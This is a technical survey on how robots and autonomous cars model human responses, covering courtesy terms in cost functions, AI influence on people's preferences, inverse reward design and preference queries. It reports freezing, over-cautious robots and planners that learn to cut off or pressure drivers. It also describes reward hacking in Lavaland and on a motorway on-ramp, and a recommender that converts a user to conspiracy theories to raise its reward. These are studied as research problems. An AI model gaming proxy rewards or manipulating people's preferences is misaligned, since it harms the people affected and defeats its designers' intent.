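| Model of the driver | Predicted reaction to the close merge | Planner's cost, close merge | Planner's cost, wide merge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | Keeps going and crashes | about 1,000 | 3 | Wide |
| Teammate | Brakes | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Wide |
| Person with a separate cost | Brakes | 1 | 3 | Close |

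The obstacle planner merges politely only because it wrongly predicts that the driver won't brake, so it would never merge in traffic with no wide gaps. Waymo once reported that one of its cars got stuck at an intersection because the human drivers on the other road never came to a full stop.

The teammate planner can err in the other direction, because it assumes people will make sacrifices for the team. If slowing down would raise the driver's cost by 2 and lower the car's by 6, the planner would predict that the driver will slow down, although the driver has no reason to care about the car's schedule.

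### The freezing robot

Over-caution is worst in crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied robots that move among pedestrians and found that, once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists. One cause is what *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls an uncertainty explosion. The planner marks off everywhere each pedestrian might go, and in a dense crowd these areas together cover all the space ahead.

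People get through dense crowds because others make room for them, and a prediction that ignores the robot's effect on pedestrians leaves this out. Trautman and Krause argued that neither predicting each pedestrian more accurately nor artificially shrinking the uncertainty deals with this problem. If people are walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor towards the robot, even a perfect prediction of where each of them would walk if the robot were not there would show no gap.

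Trautman and Krause therefore planned the robot's path using a statistical model that predicts how the members of a crowd move in relation to one another. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, the planned paths were about as good as the pedestrians' own, or better. A method that only reduced the uncertainty remained highly overcautious. People in a recording can't react to a robot, so the comparison shows that the planned paths were reasonable, but not that a real crowd would have made room. Trautman also observed that passers-by generally ignored a robot that moved with purpose but harassed one that paused, sometimes until it could no longer move.

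A robot can perform badly long before it freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. In another experiment, the robot didn't stop completely until the density reached 0.55. The paper also works through a case in which just one pedestrian meets a robot at a doorway wide enough for both.

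- If the robot predicts first and plans second, it assumes that the pedestrian will walk straight through without giving way, and it dodges unnecessarily.
- If it plans both paths together but assumes that the pedestrian's willingness to give way stays as it was in the open room, it predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then dart through the gap. It plans a similarly aggressive path for itself.
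- If it lets that willingness change as the two approach each other, it predicts that both will shift a little, and they pass through together.

The example is a single simulated case without real pedestrians, but it shows that joint planning isn't enough when the robot misjudges how much people will accommodate it.

### One optimization inside another

When the person has a separate cost function, the robot has to solve one optimization inside another. Let u_R be the robot's actions over the next few moments and u_H the person's. The response model, g, gives the person's best reply to the robot's plan:

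g(u_R) = the u_H that minimizes C_H(u_R, u_H)

The robot then minimizes its own cost with that reply taken into account:

chosen u_R = the u_R that minimizes C_R(u_R, g(u_R))

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) applied this to driving in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. In principle, the person may also be trying to influence the car, which would make the problem a full game. They chose not to solve that game because it would take too much computation and because people don't work out game-theoretic equilibria while driving. Instead, they assumed that the person can tell what the car will do over the next few moments and chooses the best response. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other follows.

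The method works as follows:

1. A person drives in a simulator among other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights that this driver gives to features such as speed, lane position and distance to other cars, which yields C_H.
2. The planner takes a candidate plan for the car and computes the person's best reply.
3. It works out how a small change in the plan would affect C_R, adjusts the plan in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats.
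4. The car carries out only the first action and then plans again.

The third step is the difficult one, because a change in the plan affects the car's cost in two ways:

total effect of u_R on C_R = direct effect + (effect of u_H on C_R) × (effect of u_R on the reply)

In the merging example, moving over sooner directly saves the car time. It also makes the driver brake, which changes the car's risk of a collision. The last factor in the formula has no simple expression because the person's reply is the result of an optimization. However, at the person's best reply, the slope of C_H with respect to u_H is zero. When the car's plan changes slightly, the reply must shift just enough to keep that slope at zero, and we can calculate the size of the shift from this condition.

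### Cutting in and backing up

Nobody programmed the manoeuvres that came out of this optimization. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, and positioned itself across two lanes to get a driver to change lanes. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Dragan told Nextgov, in *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016), that backing up works because it shows that the car isn't about to move forward, so the other driver has even less reason to fear a collision than if the car sat still. According to the article, this manoeuvre surprised the researchers.

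Sadigh and colleagues then tested whether real people would respond as the model predicted. Ten people, all with at least two years of driving experience, used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the autonomous car's reward function favored driving fast and avoiding collisions. The experimental condition added a term that rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the person.

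| Extra reward for | What the car did | Effect on participants | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person driving slowly | Merged in front | Lower squared speed | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| The person moving left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved further to the rewarded side | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| The person crossing first | Backed up at the intersection | More of them crossed first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

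The effects were clear, although the participants' movements didn't exactly match those of the model's ideal driver. The researchers wrote each effect into the reward, and the optimizer found a way to produce it. The study is evidence that a car can be made to influence people's behaviour using a fairly crude model of them. But in simulation, the car also cut in when it was rewarded simply for reaching its destination quickly, with no reward for slowing the other driver, because the driver's braking helped it get there sooner.

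The response model came from a single person's demonstrations, and the planner assumed every participant had the same cost function. A driver who is more aggressive than the modeled driver, or who is looking at a phone, might not brake. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) later showed that planning with a response model was more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle, and added actions that test what kind of driver the car is facing. People might also behave differently if they know that nobody is driving the other car. To avoid this, *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) didn't tell the 19 participants in its merging study that the other car was autonomous.

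*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) applies a similar model to a mobile robot among pedestrians, rather than to a car. Its planner predicts how people will react to the robot's movements and to explicit signals, such as sounds, and chooses between them.

Newer work relies less on the assumption that people respond optimally. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) learns directly from simulated driving how people's actions depend on what the autonomous car does, without requiring those actions to be optimal for anyone. *MPCFormer* (2025) learns the interactions between cars from data and combines them with a physical model. In one set of tests where the car had to reach a road exit, its planner succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 56% and 49% for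 two other planners. That is a large improvement, but the success rate measures only whether the car reached its own goal, not what the other drivers gave up.

### A selfish cost becomes visible

Sun, Zhan and colleagues saw a problem with this progress because autonomous cars typically have rather selfish cost functions, which cover the car's own safety, efficiency and driving quality. This did little harm while planners treated people as obstacles, since the cars stayed out of everyone's way. When the planner models how people respond to the car, the same cost function produces cars that cut people off or inch into intersections to go first. As the predictions and the optimizer improve, the outcome depends more on whether the cost function includes what people want.

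The table of merges above shows the same thing. The obstacle planner and the response planner have identical costs for the car. Improving the prediction changes the choice from the wide merge to the close one and leaves the two drivers worse off in total, by 6 to 3. Going back to bad predictions would be a poor solution, because it would bring back the frozen robot. Sun and colleagues instead added a term for the inconvenience that the car causes:

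C_R = C_self + λ × max{0, C_H − C_H(alternative)}

Here C_self is the ordinary selfish cost, C_H is the person's cost under the car's plan, and C_H(alternative) is the lowest cost the person could have achieved in an alternative situation. The courtesy weight, λ, sets how heavily the car weighs each unit of inconvenience.

In the example, the alternative is that the driver continues undisturbed. The close merge then has a cost of 1 + 5λ, and the wide merge has a cost of 3. These are equal when the weight λ is 0.4, so the car cuts in when λ is lower and gives way when it is higher.

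The simulations showed a similar pattern. As the weight rose, the car left a larger gap when it merged, until the human driver no longer had to brake. When the human-driven car was going slightly faster, a courteous car slowed down and merged behind it. At an intersection, a selfish car turned left across the path of an oncoming driver, forcing them to brake, while a courteous one waited.

Adding C_H directly to the car's cost would have been easier, but it would penalize the car for costs it didn't cause, such as time the driver loses at a red light. Sun and colleagues thought this might make the car too conservative. The max{0, …} penalizes the car for leaving someone worse off than in the alternative but doesn't reward it for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues based this on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

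### Inconvenience compared with what

How much an autonomous car inconveniences a person depends on what its behavior is compared with, and several comparisons are reasonable. Sun and colleagues tried three: the car isn't on the road at all, the car does everything it can to help the person, or the car carries on as it was. In many situations all three give the same result. They differ when, for example, a person wants to turn right onto a road and the car is approaching on that road from the left.

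Suppose that having to wait for the car costs the person 4, and turning straight away costs nothing.

| Alternative | Person's cost in the alternative | Courtesy term if the car goes first |
|---|---|---|
| The car is absent | 0 | 4 |
| The car helps as much as it can | 0 | 4 |
| The car keeps its speed | 4 | 0 |

If the comparison is with a car that keeps its speed, the robot car can go first without penalty, however large λ is. With either of the other comparisons, the robot car yields if λ is large enough. The simulated cars behaved this way. The choice of comparison is in effect a rule about who has the right of way.

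The comparison with a maximally helpful car can have stranger effects. In one simulation, the autonomous car had to pass an obstruction by using the oncoming lane, while a human driver approached in that lane and a third car waited behind. With a high courtesy weight, the autonomous car backed up to block the third car until the human driver had gone by. The cost function had no penalty for inconveniencing the third car. Sun and colleagues concede that this maneuver may not be practical on a real road.

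### Evidence from a California highway

Sun and colleagues used 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, to test whether human drivers are courteous in this sense. The recordings come from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle trajectories filmed from nearby buildings. The researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 of the lane changes to learn two cost functions. One included only selfish features (speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and safety), and the other also included the courtesy term.

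They then used each function to plan the remaining 53 lane changes. The plans made with the courtesy term were closer to what the human drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind. This result matters more than the fit to the training data, which an extra feature would improve in any case.

The evidence for courtesy is indirect. Leaving a large gap also protects the merging driver from a rear-end collision. The selfish cost function measured safety with a simple formula based on distance, and if that formula captured the danger poorly, the courtesy term may have made up for it. The data also come from left lane changes on one highway.

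### Who should set the courtesy weight

Learning λ from human drivers would make a car about as courteous as they are. Sun and colleagues doubt that this is the right target, since how people drive isn't necessarily how a car should drive. They suggest that designers might choose a higher λ, particularly for cars with no passengers, but admit that λ is difficult to set.

The passenger is an obvious candidate to choose the weight on the other driver's cost, but has a conflict of interest. In the merging example, any weight above 0.4 raises the passenger's cost by 2 and lowers the other driver's by 5. The manufacturer has a similar incentive to keep the weight low, because it sells cars to passengers, not to the drivers behind them. If every owner chooses zero, they will all keep having to brake for one another.

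People may be less selfish about this than the incentives suggest. The business news site Verdict reported on computerized experiments in which 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma, a situation where being selfish benefits a person unless everyone does it. The volunteers acted less selfishly when they programmed an autonomous vehicle than when they drove. The researchers suggested that the short-term reward is less obvious to someone who decides in advance. A driver who refuses to let another car into the queue, for example, gains a place at once. If this carries over to real cars, owners would choose a higher weight in a settings menu at home than with a dashboard button in a traffic jam.

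The driver who has to brake has no say in either case, which is a reason for a public authority to set at least a minimum. A single worldwide value would probably be wrong, though. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) discusses sociological research on how informal rules about merging, following distance and right of way vary between places. A gap that seems courteous in one city may look like hesitation in another. Some crashes happen because people with different habits misread each other, even though no one took an unusual risk.

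A single number may also not be enough to describe a driver's concern for others. Many driving models place each driver on a scale from selfish to altruistic. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that this scale confuses selfish drivers, who care only about their own safety, with reckless drivers, who don't care about anyone's. It adds that drivers usually can't see where another car is trying to go, so they can show concern only for what they can infer, such as the other person's safety and comfort. The courtesy term has the same limitation, which Sun and colleagues avoided by assuming that the car knows C_H.

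Courtesy on the road also depends on people returning favours. Shirado et al. (2023) study this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* using the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach each other on a single-lane road and the first to swerve lets the other pass. They argue that driving technology could strengthen or weaken this habit, and that the change could last beyond a single encounter. The weight in one car's cost function may therefore affect how people treat each other as well as the car.

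### When the robot changes what people want

The discussion so far assumes that C_H stays the same while the robot influences what the person does. But drivers who are cut off every day may stop minding. If a car measured inconvenience by their current feelings, its measured courtesy would then improve even though its driving had not changed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in general. It extends the standard model of sequential decisions so that the person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. The person can then score the same event differently before and after the change, and somebody has to decide which score counts.

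In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once he has seen some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further step at +100. Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them and doing nothing scores 0. Over H steps, constant exposure earns:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This is positive for any H above 2, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a broader version for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average rating after the change would be higher than any the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

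Holding the reward function constant from the start doesn't remove the problem. In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count, and find a weakness in each.

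| Judgement that counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so almost any influence is acceptable |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old views or leave the person unhappy |
| The views the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
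| The person's at each moment, with influence on their views forbidden | May allow little except doing nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One chosen version of the person's | Somebody has to choose the version, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Every version the person could come to hold | Often only doing nothing satisfies all of them |

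The last of these, their own proposal, allows a system to influence people, as a tutor or therapy chatbot is meant to, if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing, because his two versions disagree about the conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing, much as the courtesy term compares the person's cost with an alternative. Doing nothing is at least imaginable for a recommendation system, but it is impossible for a car on a busy road, because even stopping affects the drivers around it.

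## Reading a written cost function as evidence

Designers usually edit a cost function until the robot behaves well in the situations they are testing. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues did this. The finished function is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but weak evidence of what the designer wants in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method based on this observation, in which the robot treats the written function as evidence of the intended objective and interprets it in light of the situations where the designer tested it.

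In the paper's running example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalizes grass. She never thinks about lava, so her function has no sensible score for it. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the function literally, it may drive into it.

### What a proxy reveals about its designer

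Inverse reward design assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that she would rate highly in the training environment, the one she has in mind while designing:

P(w' | w, training environment) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that w' produces there)

Here w' are the weights Alice wrote and w are her true weights. This is the noisy-choice model again, with possible proxies as the options, and β sets how good a designer the robot assumes Alice to be. The proxy affects the formula only through the behaviour it produces, so two proxies that lead to the same path in training are equally good choices, even if their weights differ.

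Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target. One takes eight steps on dirt, and the other takes six steps, three of them on grass. Every step costs 1. Alice can write only two proxies: one subtracts 2 for each cell of grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, and the other ignores grass, which sends it across the lawn. She writes the one that penalizes grass. The robot considers two possible values for her true weight on grass and two for her true weight on lava, and starts with all four combinations equally likely. With β = 1, Bayes' rule gives:

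| True weight on grass | True weight on lava | True reward, dirt route | True reward, grass route | Chance that Alice writes this proxy | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | −8 | −12 | 98% | 45% |
| −2 | +10 | −8 | −12 | 98% | 45% |
| 0 | −10 | −8 | −6 | 12% | 5% |
| 0 | +10 | −8 | −6 | 12% | 5% |

The probability that Alice dislikes grass has risen from 50% to about 89%. The robot has learned nothing about lava, because neither training route crosses any. Alice's function implicitly gives lava a weight of 0, but any other number would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot has no reason to trust the 0.

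### The constant that is hard to compute

To turn the exponential into a probability, the robot must divide it by the total for all the proxies that Alice could have written:

Z(w) = the sum, over every possible proxy, of exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces)

The sum Z(w) has two terms in the example. In practice the weights can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out what behaviour each one produces. It can't skip this calculation, because Z(w) is different for each candidate w. Z(w) measures how well the alternatives would have served a designer whose true weights were w. If nearly every proxy would have served her well, her actual choice is only weak evidence for w.

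Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans with each and adds up the results. The second avoids the sum over proxies. The robot plans with Alice's proxy in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and runs an existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. A higher β means more imagined demonstrations, which makes the robot's belief more confident.

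### Planning for the worst plausible objective

Uncertainty about lava doesn't protect the robot unless the planner uses it. Suppose the robot faces a six-step route that crosses one cell of lava and a ten-step detour that avoids it. The short route earns −16 if the lava weight is −10 and +4 if it is +10, which averages −6. The detour earns −10 in both cases, so a robot that maximizes the average reward drives through the lava. That average depends only on the mean lava weight, so the robot's uncertainty about the weight doesn't affect its choice.

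Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot samples many sets of weights from its belief, finds the lowest reward each trajectory earns under any of them, and picks the trajectory whose lowest reward is highest. The lowest reward is −16 for the short route and −10 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

A less extreme rule subtracts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this on a small grid with one tile of unknown reward, using a belief learned from demonstrations. When the agent planned with the average reward, crossing the tile scored 8.0 and going round scored 5.2. When it subtracted two standard deviations, the score for crossing fell to 2.7, and the agent went round.

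One technical problem with worst-case planning is that the result depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the software measures lava relative to the short route, giving that route a lava count of 0 and the detour a count of −1. For either value of the lava weight, the gap between the two routes is the same as before, so Alice's preferences haven't changed. But the short route now earns −6 in both cases, while the detour earns either 0 or −20. Because −6 is better than the detour's worst case of −20, the planner takes the short route and drives into the lava.

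The planner therefore needs a sensible reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three and got the best results by comparing each trajectory with the average training behaviour, which makes the robot fall back on what it would have done in training. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than over a whole trajectory. The whole-trajectory approach would need a single sample of weights that heavily penalises every dangerous kind of terrain, and a limited set of samples may not include one.

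### Tests in Lavaland

The experiments used a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava when it followed the proxy literally and when it combined inverse reward design with risk-averse planning.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava but the training map contained none, as in the example above. A second version modelled reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for every cell in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that followed the proxy literally could head for the lava because it resembled the target. The cautious robot inferred that Alice could equally have meant either sensor, so it went to a cell that both identified as the target. The method reduced visits to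 lava in both versions. Shi and Knox similarly advise designers to use several different measures when a robot can exploit them, so that gaming all of them at once requires something close to the intended behaviour.

A harder version removed the lava feature. The robot instead saw each cell as 50 numbers that varied with the terrain. The designer derived the reward from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells, scoring the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. When the designer fitted the reward directly to the 50 numbers, the cautious robot again mostly avoided lava. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target. When a map had several lava cells, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one of them as the target.

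The researchers generated the proxies themselves, without human designers, so Lavaland tests what a robot can do with a proxy that fits the assumption, not whether people write such proxies. The method also can't find the true objective if none of the candidate rewards is close to it. For instance, if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants.

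The main drawback is excess caution. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In the worked example, going round leaves the robot 6 points better off if the strange cell is lava, but 14 points worse off if the cell is worth +10. A home or a street contains something new almost every day, so a robot that always planned for the worst might do very little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot to need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

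### Asking the designer to compare rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed such questions. In its example, Alice is programming an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a night flight, but she forgets to mention night flights. Her function still picks the right flight in training, a nonstop for $7, so she never notices the omission. Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was the best available.

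The active version asks Alice which of a small set of reward functions would work best in the training environment. For example, she might choose between a function that leads to a $6 night flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the $8 one reveals that she dislikes flying at night. In tests with simulated designers, small sets of randomly chosen functions led to better decisions in new environments than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the sets for their information gain improved the results further.

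This doesn't solve the lava problem. If the training environment contains no lava, every function offered produces lava-free behaviour, so no answer can reveal the weight on lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest actively choosing the environments too.

### One reward for each environment

Testing in more environments gives the robot more evidence, but it also makes the designer's job harder. A change that corrects an arm's path in one kitchen may spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combine them by inference:

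P(w | all the proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w'₁ | w, environment 1) × … × P(w'ₙ | w, environment n)

Suppose a designer writes one reward for a room with a vase and a table, and another for a room with a vase and a person. The first shows how the designer weighs the vase against the table, and the second shows how they weigh the vase against the person. Together, the two rewards imply how the designer weighs the table against the person. Averaging the written weights could mislead, because weights of 1 and 2 produce the same behaviour as weights of 10 and 20 but would count for much less in the average. The likelihood avoids this problem because it depends only on the behaviour the weights produce.

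Ratner and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for two main studies. Thirty people used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid maps. Sixty people set four weights for a simulated seven-jointed arm moving near a vase, a table and a person. Every participant wrote a separate reward for each environment and also a single reward for all of them. The researchers then measured regret, which is how far the robot's true reward fell short of the best possible, in new environments.

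On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret than writing a single reward. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The inference alone could have produced some of this gain, so the researchers also applied it to the single rewards. This lowered the single rewards' regret in the grid study, but the separate rewards still did significantly better.

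Three follow-up studies, each with 80 people, tested the limits of the method. The gains across these studies were smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret.

- **Features per map:** Separate rewards helped when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each map was about as complicated as the whole problem.
- **Number of maps:** The time saving was largest with five maps and not significant with three, seven or nine. Regret was lower throughout.
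- **Difficulty of each map:** When only a few settings of the weights worked on each map, the reduction in regret was no longer significant.

In all these studies, participants saw the ideal trajectory and only had to find weights that reproduced it. The results show that dividing the work helps people translate a known behaviour into numbers, but not whether designers would recognize the right behaviour without being shown it.

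### Looking for environments where objectives disagree

Ratner and colleagues chose the environments in advance. In practice, an engineer may have data from millions of miles of driving and time to look at a few dozen scenes. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had the software choose. Their method works as follows:

1. The designer writes a reward for a starting environment, and the software updates its belief about the true weights.
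2. The software draws 64 other environments at random and plans in each of them with 500 sets of weights sampled from the belief.
3. For each environment, it estimates the information gain from seeing the designer's reward for it.
4. It presents the environment with the highest gain, and the designer can watch what the robot would do there under the current reward.
5. The designer revises the reward, and the process repeats.

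If all the plausible weights lead to the same trajectory in an environment, the reward the designer writes for that environment can't help tell those weights apart. The search therefore favours environments where plausible weights lead to different trajectories. The current reward is also more likely to fail in these environments, although the software doesn't search for failures directly.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, such as speed and distance to other cars. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret more than showing random scenes or the scenes that looked hardest, where cars and cones were closest. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

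Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards for the car. They spent ten minutes learning the features, then completed four rounds of design under each of the three ways of choosing scenes, with three random starting points, for a total of 36 designs. There was no true reward for comparison, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, covering problems such as collisions, speeding, uncomfortable acceleration and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the information-gain method caused the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's behaviour as worse in the scenes this method chose than in the scenes that looked hardest, which suggests that the method was better at exposing failures.

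In some of the scenes with the strongest ratings, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules. A search for rule violations would not have found these near misses, but they show the designer that the reward lets the car drive too close to other vehicles. This evidence is useful, but it comes from a few designs in one simplified task.

The search also takes a lot of computation. Each proposal requires plans for 500 × 64 = 32,000 combinations of weights and environments. He and Dragan's software could plan about 158 trajectories a second in large batches, and a proposal took four minutes. At its unbatched speed of 2.57 a second, the same work would take about three and a half hours. The other cars in the simulation drove at a constant speed, so the search couldn't find failures that depend on how drivers react. It also can't propose anything outside its collection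 of environments, so if the collection contains no lava, the search will never show the designer any.

### How well designers judge what they see

All these methods assume that designers can get good behaviour in the environments they consider, even if their formulas are wrong elsewhere. There is plenty of evidence that people find the formulas hard to get right. Muslimani and colleagues found that 55% of practitioners did no better than chance when choosing between two rewards for the Hungry Thirsty world without an alignment score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the rewards of the five who couldn't see the coefficient landed on the pad in 20% of runs, compared with 63% for the six who could. The participants watched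 an expert's preferred landings but couldn't train an agent and watch the result, so the study tests their skill with numbers more than their judgement of behaviour.

Although Booth's participants could train agents and watch them, more than half wrote rewards that failed in the hardest layout. A robot that assumed a high β would treat these faulty rewards as accurate descriptions of what the designers wanted. Lowering β makes the robot rely less on the written reward, but it then learns less from good designers too.

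A low β also doesn't help much with systematic mistakes. The formulas treat errors as independent, so the robot quickly becomes nearly certain when several proxies agree. In the table above, Alice's proxy favours the hypothesis that she dislikes grass by about 8 to 1. Five proxies from five similar maps would raise this to about 38,000 to 1. If Alice made the same mistake on every map, the robot would be almost certain of something false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name biased errors as a problem for future work.

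The designer may also misunderstand the robot or its surroundings. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who confuses the switches will reward pressing the wrong one. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases like this, no reward function both looks right to the supervisor and works for the robot, so there is no single true reward to infer. The switch example depends on rewarding the press. A reward for reaching the safe state would still be correct if the supervisor confused the switches, which is another reason to reward outcomes.

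Mechergui and Sreedharan's alternative infers which states the person expects the robot to reach or avoid, and asks the person about any that remain uncertain. In five kinds of grid world, it met every expectation after 1 to 14 questions on average, depending on the grid. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated about one to six expectations on average. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because the simplified version left out the Bayesian inference and couldn't ask questions. The new method was also given a full description of the person's mistaken beliefs, which a real robot would first have to learn.

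### Repairing the proxy

Recent methods rely less on the designer's cost function having worked in training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still prepares for many possible objectives. It trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, defined as those that correlate well enough with the true reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a proxy that may already fail badly in training. In one of their tests, a reward for average traffic speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp, so that nobody can merge and slow the traffic down. Their method keeps the written function and learns a correction:

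repaired reward = proxy + correction

The software trains a policy on the current reward, then requests a comparison between a trajectory from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as a simple imitation of human drivers. If the proxy ranks the pair correctly, the method is designed to leave its scores unchanged. If not, the method favours lowering the worse trajectory's score over raising the better one's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this rule because most known cases of reward hacking involve a function that scores some bad behaviour too highly.

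The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a toy task about watering tomatoes. By the end of training in all four, the method matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from comparisons alone. It usually needed fewer comparisons. The reference policy didn't have to be good, because even a randomly initialized one gave the method something useful to contrast with the failing behaviour. But the answers came from a noisy-choice model applied to each benchmark's true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with real people's answers.

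## Choosing which behaviours to ask a person to compare

When a person compares two trajectories, their answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both possibilities are equally likely. A demonstration can give the robot much more, but demonstrating a task on an arm with seven joints is hard, and people who can't do it may still know which of two attempts they prefer. Because each answer reveals so little, it matters which questions the robot asks. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 trajectories, and a person might have the patience to compare only 30.

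Robots that choose their own questions typically work in a loop:

1. The robot holds a belief over the weights, usually in the form of many sampled sets of weights.
2. It generates candidate pairs of trajectories, for example by taking random actions in a simulator.
3. It scores each pair by how useful the person's answer is likely to be.
4. It shows the person the pair with the highest score and records the choice.
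5. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule and returns to step 2.

Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems. Most systems therefore look only one question ahead, and their choice of question depends heavily on the score they use in step 3.

### Removing volume from the belief

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced a popular score, volume removal, in 2017. When a person answers A, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would answer A. The results add up to less than 1, so the software rescales them. The volume removed is the amount missing before the rescaling. It equals 1 − P(A), where P(A) is the chance of answer A averaged over the belief. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, score a query by the smaller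 of the volumes that its two answers would remove:

volume removal = min{1 − P(A), 1 − P(B)}

The score uses the smaller value because the person might give the answer that removes less. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the robot assigns both answers equal probability.

This rule would work very well if people never made mistakes, because a question with equally likely answers would rule out half of the belief. But people sometimes guess, and the robot also considers both answers equally likely when it expects the person to guess at random. The belief still loses half its volume in that case, but only because the probability of every set of weights is halved, so rescaling restores the belief exactly as it was.

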